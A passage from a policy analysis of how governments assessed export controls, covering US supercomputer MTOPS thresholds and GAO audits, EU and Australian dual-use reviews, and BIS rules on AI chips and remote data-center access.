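GAO then asked the ten companies and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making such a computer. The others either would not introduce one in 2002 or had no plans to, because there was little demand and little software for so powerful a machine. Data from a market research firm showed no shipments in the first quarter of the year. Unisys's director of government affairs also co-chaired the coalition, although GAO did not suggest that this had influenced the forecast.

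The Commerce Department could have tested the forecast with a foreign availability assessment, a formal procedure in its own regulations. Officials told the auditors that they had not done one because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials later added that the department lacked the resources. Instead, officials had met with industry and other agencies and looked at the manufacturers' websites. Commerce said that it had also completed a market analysis, but did not provide it when the auditors asked.

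Commerce was more skeptical of makers of chip manufacturing equipment. They had argued, and supplied evidence, that foreign competitors were already selling to restricted destinations, but the department rejected their case.

Few sales were at stake. In 2001, Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and rejected only one. Six of the approved applications were for China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year. Exporters therefore gained little from the change, and the government lost a power to refuse sales that it had rarely used. The government also lost the power to set conditions on where each computer was located and how it was used, but those conditions were already hard to enforce, since Commerce still had more than 700 visits to computers in China to make.

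The December 2001 report met the second and third requirements no better than earlier reports had. Defense officials said that they had no list of military uses and doubted that anyone could make one. The new threshold freed computers up to 190,000 MTOPS from control, and these met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The report dismissed the danger from countries that had no experience with fast computers, but did not discuss China and Russia, which had a lot of experience with them. Earlier that year, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that computers with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's weapon designers.

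By GAO's count, this was the seventh revision since 1993. Together, the revisions had raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS. Faster chips explain only part of that increase. In August 2000, officials assumed a computer with eight processors of about 3,250 MTOPS each. In December 2001, they assumed 32 processors of about 5,900 MTOPS each, so the number of processors quadrupled while the speed of each less than doubled. Hardly any companies were selling computers that large.

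### Why MTOPS stopped working

Experts had given up on MTOPS as a measure by 2000. That December, GAO reported that, as a separate problem, the control system was ineffective whatever threshold officials chose.

MTOPS depended almost entirely on processor speed and left out how quickly memory could supply data and how well the computer's parts were connected. Even the experts who judged the measure adequate in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. A better formula could reduce that error.

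No formula for rating single computers could account for clustering. By 1999, engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, two and a half times the threshold that took effect in August 2000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". One Indian computer center advertised its own cluster design even though the center was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programs. A Commerce advisory committee examined three alternatives to MTOPS and found that none solved the problem. The President's reports of 2000 discussed clustering but did not mention that clusters had already passed the new thresholds.

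At the 2001 hearing, Senator Robert Bennett gave a more extreme example. An internet provider called Juno planned to run calculations on its subscribers' idle home computers, and it predicted that the combined machines would be the fastest supercomputer in the world. Bennett thought any study of the subject would be out of date within months.

Scientists at Los Alamos said clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without the manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The 85,000 threshold was higher than the performance of the best cluster made from ordinary parts, so buyers could avoid this work by ordering a complete machine.

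Officials had trouble dropping MTOPS because Congress had written it into the 1998 Act. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the law. Partly for the same reason, the United States had refused in December 2001 to support a European proposal to remove MTOPS from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinate controls on dual-use goods.

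### The government's defense

The State Department gave the best reply to the 2002 audit. It admitted gaps in the December 2001 report but denied that they undermined the report's main finding that governments could no longer control fast computers effectively. It argued that clusters could do the same work as controlled machines in the vast majority of cases, and that some of the restricted countries might be among the best at building them. It added that weapons design did not need instant results, so an engineer with a slower computer would just have to wait a little longer. Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving from large central computers to networks and clusters.

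The Commerce Department added that the Act's criteria ignored clustering, and quoted GAO's 2000 conclusion that controls on individual machines were ineffective. GAO, which still objected to a higher threshold, answered that clustering meant less speed and more effort for buyers, and that selling them a complete 190,000 MTOPS computer removed those drawbacks. It also pointed out that the State Department's argument had not been the stated basis for the new threshold.

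The dispute was about how much a buyer lost by having to use a cluster, and the government had no agreed answer. A Defense Department study in October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American manufacturers' machines and did not justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer. Two senior Pentagon offices thought clustering had made all the controls ineffective, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's technology security office thought the obstacles were still significant.

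Later evidence supports the State Department's view of the general trend. By November 2005, 360 of the world's 500 fastest listed computers were clusters, according to the Commerce Department. This suggests that requiring a licence for single machines would not have held China or Russia back for long, though it does not show that either could easily have used a cluster for weapons work in 2002.

### A new formula and the same gap

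In 2004, Commerce convened a panel of experts, as GAO had recommended four years earlier, and the panel agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It measures how many trillion additions and multiplications a computer can do per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. It gives more weight to computers with vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, because these were more often specialized machines. BIS put the formula into force on 24 April 2006, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006).

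The President set the new threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second and sent Congress the required report. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report still did not fully address any of the three requirements. Officials had done more work this time. A group from government and industry spent two years on the question, compared results from many sources and consulted Japan. But Defense officials admitted that they had not recorded how they got from the data to 0.75, so outsiders could not check the figure. GAO also noted that Commerce had attached extensive conditions to its licences for 29 computers since 2002, 28 of which would no longer need a licence under the new threshold.

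The Defense Department now said openly that fully analyzing every military use was impractical because there were too many uses and computers changed too fast. It had not said so in the President's report, and the agencies had not asked Congress to relax the requirement.

Section 1211 is still law. The U.S. Code prints it as a note to the export control provisions and lists no amendment after October 2000.

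### Whether the duty failed

The requirement may have failed because nothing enforced it. Auditors found every report they examined from 1999 to 2006 inadequate, and no threshold changed as a result. In 2002 GAO suggested that Congress might forbid further changes until the government complied. Congress left the law as it was, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

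But strict enforcement would also have done damage. If Congress had blocked every inadequate report from July 1999 onward, the limits for tier 3 would have stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. By 2004 exporters would have needed a licence to sell many new desktop computers to an Indian bank. Officials could never have fully complied, because nobody could list all potential military uses. The law did stop President Clinton from ending the computer controls altogether. In January 2001 he said that he favored ending them but kept them because the Act required them.

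The other reading is that the duty exposed weak reasoning that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The 2002 audit supports this. Officials had to put a forecast in writing, naming companies and a date, so auditors could test it by contacting ten manufacturers. The auditors published their findings seven months after the announcement, whereas their audit of the 1996 thresholds had taken more than two and a half years to appear. The audits probably also helped end the use of MTOPS, although the computer industry and most Wassenaar members wanted that too.

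The second reading is the better one as far as information goes, but the information arrived too late to affect the decision because GAO published its findings on the 190,000 threshold five months after it took effect. Congress could have dealt with this by requiring the audit before the change, or by making the new level lapse if the forecast proved wrong.

Congress had also asked for the wrong analysis. Officials told the auditors that they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what they believed they could control. The decision therefore depended mainly on clustering and the cost of tracking machines, neither of which section 1211 mentioned. If the section had required an estimate of what a buyer would lose by using a cluster, the State Department would have had to support its best argument with evidence before the threshold rose.

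## How other dual-use goods have been assessed

No President fully met section 1211's requirement to account for every military use of a fast computer. Officials assessing other dual-use goods have mostly asked narrower questions, such as whether a buyer can get the product elsewhere, how many staff a new control would need, or what companies lose while they wait for a licence. They usually answered these questions within months, sometimes with figures, almost none of which concerned security.

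### Chip-etching machines from China

US regulations contain a formal procedure for assessing claims of foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gathers evidence from whoever made the claim, from industry and from other departments, then makes a recommendation to the Commerce Secretary. According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a Secretary who finds that foreign availability exists must lift the national security control unless the President overrides the finding. BIS rules give the Secretary four months to decide. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a President who keeps the control must begin negotiations, and two committees of Congress receive an explanation of the national security interest.

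This gives an assessment more force than the section 1211 reports had, because a positive finding ends the control unless the President publicly defends it.

In July 2014, SEMI, a trade association of companies that supply chip factories, used the procedure to challenge a control on anisotropic plasma dry etching equipment. These machines use electrically charged gas to cut fine, straight-sided features into silicon, and factories use them to make chips for both mobile networks and radar. SEMI claimed that Chinese suppliers offered machines of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective.

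The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened an assessment in September 2014, covering machines for features of 65 nanometers or less. The public had 15 days to comment, according to *International Trade Compliance Update* (2014). In February 2015, BIS announced in *Foreign Availability Determination* (2015) that it agreed with SEMI. It also gave the State Department a proposal to remove the machines from the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States could not change the shared list alone because Wassenaar members decide by consensus.

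BIS could finish quickly because it had only one question to answer. It did not have to estimate the cost of the control or the machines' value to China's military, or judge whether another procedure would work better. The Commerce Department could have asked the same question about 32-processor computers in 2001.

The control covered every machine for features of 65 nanometers or less, so a Chinese machine could match the least advanced of them without matching the best. The finding was therefore good evidence that the old cut-off was out of date, but weak evidence about a stricter one. BIS put new controls on chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022 and later extended them to Macau (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

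The foreign availability procedure applies only to national security controls, and the eCFR lists an exemption for encryption products that moved from the arms list to the Commerce Control List in 1996. This exemption is strange because so many ordinary goods contain encryption. The procedure was still in the regulations in June 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* still cites the Export Administration Act, which Congress replaced in 2018, as its authority.

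Analysts can also check how common a product is before anyone proposes to control it. In 1991 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published criteria for recognizing a commodity. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), a group of American and Russian computer scientists, applied them to microprocessors in *High-Performance Computing*. They noted that manufacturers made these chips in volumes of 100,000 or more, that a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds, that owners replaced broken ones instead of repairing them, and that sellers outside the Western allies stocked them. Not every chip met the criteria, but the group expected all of them to do so within a very few years.

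The same group found that the parts of one product can differ greatly in how easy they are to copy. Intel built a parallel computer mostly from ordinary components, but its communications chips were proprietary, and the hardware was nearly useless without Intel's system software. Testing only the processors would have made the whole machine look easier to copy than it was.

### Plus and minus signs in Brussels

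The European Commission tried to assess a whole system of controls at once when it proposed to rewrite the EU's dual-use rules. Its trade department began work in 2014, hired outside researchers to collect data, and held a public consultation in 2015. The results are in the Commission's *Report on the EU Export Control Policy Review* (2016).

The Commission considered five options:

1. Keep the existing rules.
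2. Support national authorities with guidance, training and shared computer systems.
3. Clarify the rules and let more exporters use general licences, which cover a type of export without separate approval for each sale.
4. Control exports of surveillance technology, such as spyware, that governments might use to violate human rights.
5. Create a central EU licensing agency.

It dropped the last option without a detailed assessment, because the costs looked considerable and hardly anyone supported it.

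The EU had no official statistics on dual-use production or trade, so the European Commission relied heavily on surveys. In one, 81 percent of companies called the paperwork heavy and time-consuming. The Commission's licensing records showed that individual licences made up 76 percent of all authorisations. Experts told the Commission that an export under a general licence cost a company about a quarter as much to handle as one under an individual licence, and cost the authorities as little as one-eleventh as much. The Commission estimated that electronic licensing would cost €2 million to €3 million, but said it lacked the data to quantify the effect of every action it was considering.

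The Commission estimated that the surveillance controls would require one extra full-time post and expected any economic harm to fall on a small number of specialized companies. It did not estimate lost sales or how many abuses the controls would prevent. As evidence of benefit, it cited repressive governments' misuse of European products. It also noted that Britain made 18 percent of its refusals of dual-use exports in 2014 on human rights grounds, so some authorities were already applying a human rights test.

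Consultation was more useful in this case than the cost figures. Security researchers use tools that resemble spyware to find weaknesses in software, and industry warned that a careless control could make the internet less safe. Police forces worried that their suppliers would move abroad. The Commission therefore suggested covering only products specially designed for surveillance.

The Commission also compared procedures, which US officials had failed to do for computers. With a list of technical descriptions, companies would know exactly what they could not sell freely. A catch-all control would let authorities stop an unlisted product if they had evidence of misuse, but companies would find it harder to predict. Requiring companies to check their customers would cover more exports but cost small firms more. The Commission expected each procedure to have broadly the same effect on human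 rights, and thought a combination would do better.

The Commission rated each option on nine criteria, giving up to two plus signs for a benefit and a minus sign for a harm. These are the totals if each sign counts as one point.

| Option | Total over nine criteria | Prevention of human rights abuses |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and support | +5 | 0 |
| Clearer rules and general licences | +13 | 0 |
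| Surveillance controls | +3 | +2 |

The Commission recommended combining the clearer rules with the surveillance controls, and only gradually starting parts of the guidance and support option. This can be reasonable, because the Commission considered controls on surveillance technology indispensable and no other option provided them. But the recommendation did not follow from the signs, and the Commission published no weights, so readers who disagree cannot tell how much more it valued human rights than, say, lighter paperwork.

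Some of the signs are also questionable. The clearer rules received two plus signs for preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, although the licensing authorities feared that more general licences would slightly weaken security. The Commission thought reporting and audits could address this risk.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved the assessment but asked the Commission to quantify the effects where possible. The Commission added more licensing data and a longer explanation of why it could not quantify more. The EU adopted new dual-use rules in 2021, and the Commission had planned to evaluate them five years after they took effect.

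### Australia's A$614 million

Australia had better records and produced a numerical estimate. In 2021 it formed the AUKUS defense partnership with Britain and the United States. The US government offered to let Australia receive most controlled goods without a licence if Australian controls became comparable to US controls. Australia would have to control three more activities: giving listed technology to certain foreigners inside Australia, passing on listed goods from one foreign country to another, and providing certain military-related services.

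The Australian Department of Defence's *Impact Analysis Strengthening Australia's Export Control Framework* (2023) compared the existing rules with two versions of the new law, one with exceptions for low-risk cases and one without. The department had first tried and failed to persuade the US government that Australia's safeguards were already good enough. The analysis estimated costs over ten years, discounting future amounts by 7 percent a year.

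| Cost over ten years | Existing rules (A$ million) | New law with exceptions (A$ million) | Saving (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay while US officials process licences | 637.4 | 0 | 637.4 |
| Compliance by companies and universities | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Running the Australian regulator | 56.7 | 88.3 | −31.7 |
| Total | 706.3 | 92.5 | 613.8 |

The saving from shorter delays is larger than the whole net benefit. The department assumed that American suppliers borrow money while they wait for a licence and pass the interest on to Australian customers:

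*yearly cost of delay = value of controlled US exports to Australia × (days of processing ÷ 365) × interest rate*

For example, at 8.5 percent interest, a 33-day wait on A$11 billion of goods costs about A$85 million, which is close to the department's figure for the first year.

Predicting how many foreign employees and students would need permits was harder, because Australia had never required them. The department based its estimate on the United States, which received about 2,200 such applications a year. Australia's economy is a fifteenth of the size, so the department expected about 150, or 5.8 percent of the foreigners in relevant jobs and courses. When it tested a share of 50 percent instead, the net benefit fell only to A$557.5 million.

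That is a sensible test of a weak assumption, but the result depends much more on the department's assumption that all the delay on US goods would disappear. According to AIDN, an Australian defense industry network, the final arrangement freed over 70 percent of US defense exports to Australia under American arms rules, and over 80 percent of trade under BIS's rules. If delays fell by 70 to 80 percent, the saving would be about A$446 million to A$510 million and the net benefit about A$420 million to A$490 million.

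The law would be worthwhile even if it removed much less delay than estimated. The other two items add up to a net cost of A$23.6 million, so the law breaks even if it removes 4 percent of the estimated delay.

The savings came from looser American licensing, though, so they are not evidence that Australia's three new controls improved security. The department called the national security benefit "major" but did not quantify it. It also left out lost sales, foreign buyers' compliance costs, and the cost of enforcement by the border force and the federal police.

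The government had little time to use public comments. It published the draft law on 7 November 2023 and closed the consultation on 17 November. Jeffrey (2023), a deputy secretary in the department, certified the analysis three days later, and ministers introduced the law on 30 November. Australian Defence Ministers' *New legislation to unlock billions of dollars for AUKUS industry partners* (2023) attributes the A$614 million partly to "unlocking investment opportunities", which the analysts had expressly left out of the figure.

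### What the first two years showed

The new law took effect in September 2024. By October 2025, exporters had used the licence-free route more than 1,200 times for over A$150 million of goods, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Hear from the Regulator* (2025). Before the change, Australia assessed about 900 applications a year for exports to Britain and the United States, worth about A$5 billion.

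Those two sums are not comparable because applicants estimate the value of a permit themselves, a permit may cover several years, and its holder does not have to export anything. The much lower figure for actual use suggests that permit values are a poor guide to trade. It has no bearing on the A$637 million saving, which depends on imports.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026) still lists 261 permits for the United States and 148 for Britain in the year to June 2026, though one permit can cover both countries. The department received 3,925 applications of all kinds that year, compared with "over 3,000" a year before the law. Growth in trade and the new controls could both have added applications, so the increase does not prove that the exemption failed to save work.

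The department promised a fuller review, which it expected to begin in 2027, about two years after the new offences took effect. It plans to compare trade, permit numbers and processing times, and to ask companies and universities about their costs.

### Which parts officials managed to count

In this table, Australia has two rows because it loosened some controls and tightened others in the same law.

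| Case | Were costs counted? | Were benefits counted? | Were alternatives compared? | Were results checked later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US control on etching machines, 2014–15 | No | No | No | The assessment was itself a check on an existing control |
| EU dual-use rules, 2016 | Partly, mainly staff and computer systems | Mostly as plus signs | Yes, four of the five options | Evaluation planned after five years |
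| Australia's licence-free trade, 2023 | Yes, for the regulator and exporters | Yes, mainly shorter delays | Yes, including persuading the US without a new law | Early figures on use, with a review planned for 2027 |
| Australia's new controls, 2023 | Partly, without police and border costs | No | Yes, with and without exceptions | Same planned review |

Officials were able to count staff, paperwork and waiting time because their existing licensing systems recorded them. They also found it practical to check foreign supply for one well-defined product and to compare several procedures qualitatively. They had no licensing records for a new kind of control, so Australia had to use an application rate from the United States.

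The governments reviewed here consistently described the security benefit in words or symbols rather than numbers. The US Treasury did the same for its 2024 investment rules, as Heifetz complained. None of these governments stated how many dangerous transfers it expected a new control to stop.

The Commission planned to monitor the number of refused licences, but that number can understate a control's effect. The Australian Department of Defence refused no export applications under its customs law between April and June 2026, but the law may still have prevented sales. Exporters may not apply for sales they expect officials to refuse, or may withdraw when officials ask questions. To estimate a control's effect, officials would also need to know which sales companies gave up.

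A forecast of applications is much easier to test, but only if someone publishes the matching figure. Australia predicted about 150 applications a year for foreign staff and students, but its annual report gives only one total, 578, for all permits under the Defence Trade Controls Act, which also covers sending technology abroad electronically. The department could show whether its forecast was right by reporting permits for foreign staff and students separately.

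## What the US government analysed before its AI chip rules

For one of its AI chip rules, which covers chip factories around the world, the US government published estimates that add up to about 569 hours of paperwork a year. Australian officials, who control a much smaller trade, published a ten-year cost estimate before their export control law reached parliament.

BIS issued six main rules on AI chips and the machines that make them between October 2022 and November 2026. All six were interim final rules, so each had legal force before its comment period ended.

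| Rule | What it added | White House role | Public comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast AI chips and chipmaking machines going to China | Budget office reviewed it | After release; BIS answered some a year later |
| October 2023 | Licences for slightly slower chips, and for more countries | Budget office reviewed it | After release; BIS answered some in April 2024 |
| December 2024 | Controls on fast memory and more chipmaking machines | Listed as not significant | Until 14 March 2025 |
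| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips | Listed as significant | Until 15 May 2025 |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | Checks on who designs the chips that factories make | Not significant | Until 14 March 2025 |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licences for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies | Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it | Until 19 January 2027 |

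Under Executive Order 12866, the White House budget office reviews rules classed as "significant", and the agency must prepare a detailed cost-benefit assessment for the economically largest of them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rules of December 2024 and January 2025, the threshold for that assessment was an effect of at least $200 million a year. The Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) classes the December rule as "Substantive, Nonsignificant". A public database of federal rules marks BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, as significant. That label alone does not show whether officials expected the rule's effect to reach $200 million a year.

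### Preparing the first rules

According to GAO, BIS prepared the 2022 and 2023 rules using comments it had collected in 2018 and information from the National Security Council in January 2022. Energy Department specialists helped with the science, and BIS asked experts in agencies and companies how to set the technical limits.

Most of this work concerned where to put the cut-off. GAO's list of steps includes no estimate of what the controls would cost or how many chips they would stop. GAO was describing the process, not evaluating it, so officials may have made such an estimate privately. If they did, it missed that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. BIS later gave this as its reason for tightening the limits in October 2023. Nvidia had designed chips for China to fit just under the first limits.

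BIS introduced cheaper procedures only after the first controls were in force. Since late 2023, exporters of certain chips to Macau and countries under US arms embargoes have been able to notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. BIS has up to 25 days to tell them whether they need one. By December 2024 it had received 66 of these notices, compared with 938 in a similar period under the 1998 system for fast computers. The procedure was therefore cheap to run, although exporters may have filed few notices because they expected officials to object.

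In 2024 BIS added two exceptions that require no notice. One covers certain chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, and it excludes sales to China. The other covers chipmaking machines going to countries with equivalent controls. GAO reports that BIS meant all three exceptions to reduce supply chain disruption. If BIS had compared them with a licence requirement in 2022, companies might have avoided some of that disruption.

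An early estimate could have used the industry's own figures, though they needed checking. In its *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association put overseas markets at more than 80 percent of US chip sales and argued that those sales pay for research. Other estimates put the share nearer 70 percent. BIS could have asked companies for their sales of the controlled chips, which matter much more to the cost of the controls than the industry's total exports.

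### The foundry rule's 569 hours

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. The October 2023 rule told foundries to investigate an order if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the foundry rule, explains that this warning sign failed because chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the TPP limit, and because a customer could order a chip just below the transistor count and have a packaging company build it into a faster product.

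Foundries often could not verify what a customer told them about a chip's speed. Contracts might forbid them to analyse the design file, and the file might not reveal the speed anyway. BIS therefore switched to properties that a foundry can verify. A foundry knows which generation of manufacturing process it is using, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

A foundry can overcome the rule's presumption that advanced chips need a licence if BIS trusts the chip's designer or packaging company. BIS's first lists named 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and 24 packaging companies.

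This is a good published answer to one question in a prior analysis, whether the needed data exist. BIS had worked out who held the information and why they could not share it, and it changed the rule's measure as a result. The answer was still incomplete, because the Semiconductor Industry Association found practical gaps such as the unclear status of dummy transistors.

BIS did much less analysis of costs. It expected 375 more licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, or about 184 hours. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, taking 385 hours. The total of 569 hours is less than a third of what one full-time employee works in a year.

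This estimate looks low even for paperwork alone. It assumes an average of 14 minutes for each of the 1,704 submissions, but foundries' new reports to BIS must include a customer vetting form and a description of each type of controlled chip sold to that customer. BIS could test the forecast by publishing how many applications and reports it received.

BIS repeated the presidential instruction to assess the costs and benefits of alternatives, then stated that the rule was not significant. Its statement on rulemaking requirements gave no dollar figure for costs or benefits. BIS also prepared no analysis of the effects on small companies. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires that analysis only when an agency must by law propose a rule and take comments before issuing it. Export controls are exempt from that step, and therefore from the analysis too.

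BIS's analysis of the benefits was just as limited. It wrote that its controls had been effective but had "not entirely prevented" diversion, citing press reports, public comments, industry analysis and other government information. It did not estimate how many chips had reached China. Without that estimate, nobody can judge whether 375 extra applications are too many or too few.

BIS also used the foundry rule to correct the December 2024 rule, six weeks after publishing it, and extended the December rule's comment period to 14 March 2025, the same deadline as the foundry rule's. Being quick to correct is an advantage of interim rules, but companies may have to rebuild compliance systems they have only just set up.

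### A worldwide rule that BIS dropped

The AI Diffusion Rule had the widest reach of the six. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required licences worldwide, with exemptions and easier terms for many buyers.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the rule let buyers in 18 allied countries and territories get chips without individual licences. For many other countries, officials would presume approval until purchases reached a national cap, while for the most sensitive ones they would presume denial. A small-order allowance covered up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year for each customer, or about 1,700 H100s. American cloud companies could get one authorization to build data centers in most of the world if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled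 chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

Every cap and percentage needed its own justification, because each could block honest buyers while still letting smugglers through. BIS allowed four months for comments on them, its longest initial comment period for any of the 2025 and 2026 rules. On 13 May 2025, two days before comments closed, BIS announced under the new administration that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

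BIS had no replacement ready for the AI Diffusion Rule, and it was unclear for more than a year which earlier requirements still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that exporters still needed licences for chips meant for companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, even if the chips were being shipped elsewhere. That requirement was older than the rule, so dropping the rule had not removed it.

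National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips while Chinese companies rented computing power in neighboring countries. Import figures cannot distinguish chips rented to Chinese companies from smuggled chips or those serving local and American customers, but they did show officials which countries to examine.

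BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, 22 months after issuing it. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The same document contained the replacement, the remote access rule, which took effect that day.

### Where 12 million TPP falls

The remote access rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to the computing power a foreign data center provides to covered companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

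The H100 is rated at 15,832 TPP, close to 16,000:

*12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips*

With the exact rating, it takes 758 chips to exceed the threshold. The number falls quickly for newer hardware, as these figures from the National Law Review show.

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Smallest number over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
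| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

BIS describes computing power above the threshold as "significant". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not define the word, and the National Law Review notes that BIS does not say what hardware the threshold corresponds to. The description also does not explain why BIS set the threshold at 12 million rather than 5 million or 50 million.

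BIS's earlier numbers don't explain the threshold either. WilmerHale calls it "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much in a small order. The comparison is only partly fair, because the old allowance counted one customer's yearly purchases, whoever used the chips, while the new threshold counts only the computing power that covered companies can use. A data center with 100,000 chips and no such customers stays below the threshold, though its suppliers have to be able to show that. In May 2025, BIS had also advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site could run roughly 7,000 of them.

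DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. A Chinese company renting 750 H100s could do the same amount of work in about five months without crossing the threshold. The threshold is therefore too high to prevent models of that size. If officials were worried only about models that need 50 times as much computation, they could have set it much higher and reviewed fewer licences.

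In a 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. That aim suggests a threshold near zero but does not settle the number. Any higher threshold is a compromise between security and the cost of licensing small customers, and to choose it well, officials would need to know how many customers of each size there are.

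BIS adds up the access that covered companies have at one data center or across "linked data centers", which share work as a unified whole. A Chinese company might stay under the 12 million threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, if BIS did not treat the sites as linked. Training one model across ten sites is difficult, but the work of running a finished model for many users is easy to divide.

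A data center under the threshold can still need a licence, because BIS now interprets a 2023 control as covering any data center where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power. A site with 600 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, is under the 12 million threshold but covered by the 2023 control. A site with 100,000 chips that rents 40 percent of them to the same company is over the threshold but not covered by the 2023 control.

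The new rule also has to be consistent with what BIS allows China to buy. In January 2026, BIS told officials to review sales of certain chips to China, including the H200, case by case. They will review licences for remote access the same way. If they approve many H200 sales, Chinese companies will have less need to rent access to chips, and the 12 million threshold will matter less.

### Five countries and an exception for shopping

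The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA. Holland & Knight says licences are also required for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies.

Officials will consider how well each government enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS, the National Law Review reports. These review criteria give governments a reason to cooperate. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). To judge the choice of countries, outsiders would also need an estimate of the share of each country's imported chips that had gone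 missing.

BIS made an exception for a common, fairly harmless use. Data centers may provide computing power to covered companies for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or videos to users, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS and the company uses the system only for that purpose. But a data center operator usually cannot see what a customer's programs compute, so BIS will depend heavily on the customer's honesty.

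The rule has affected some companies far from China. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers in Israel can no longer qualify as "authorized" designers and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them by name. Officials may have intended this, but if they didn't, a few days of consultation would probably have revealed this effect.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

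BIS responds that it is still regulating hardware. It has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods, and it called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". If a data center starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, which can require a licence even though the chips have not moved.

The argument is strongest for new sales, because an exporter can refuse to ship until it knows how the buyer will use the chips. It is weaker for data centers that installed chips before the rule existed. Those already providing significant computing power to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

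Since 2023, the older control has required exporters to get a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China or another restricted country. BIS now says that this phrase always covered a company that remotely used most of a data center's capacity. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and the National Law Review describes them as retroactive.

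If BIS is right, some operators have been breaking the law for three years while believing their business was legal; otherwise, BIS has applied a new restriction to past conduct. Either way, operators and their lenders could not have planned for the cost. A court may have to decide whether BIS is right, but the Export Control Reform Act limits judicial review, so a company would probably have to challenge BIS's basic authority, as FedEx did without success.

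### Why BIS took comments afterwards

For the foundry rule, BIS relied on the exemption in the Export Control Reform Act and on the general exception for military and foreign affairs. Its practical reason in 2022 and 2023 was to prevent stockpiling.

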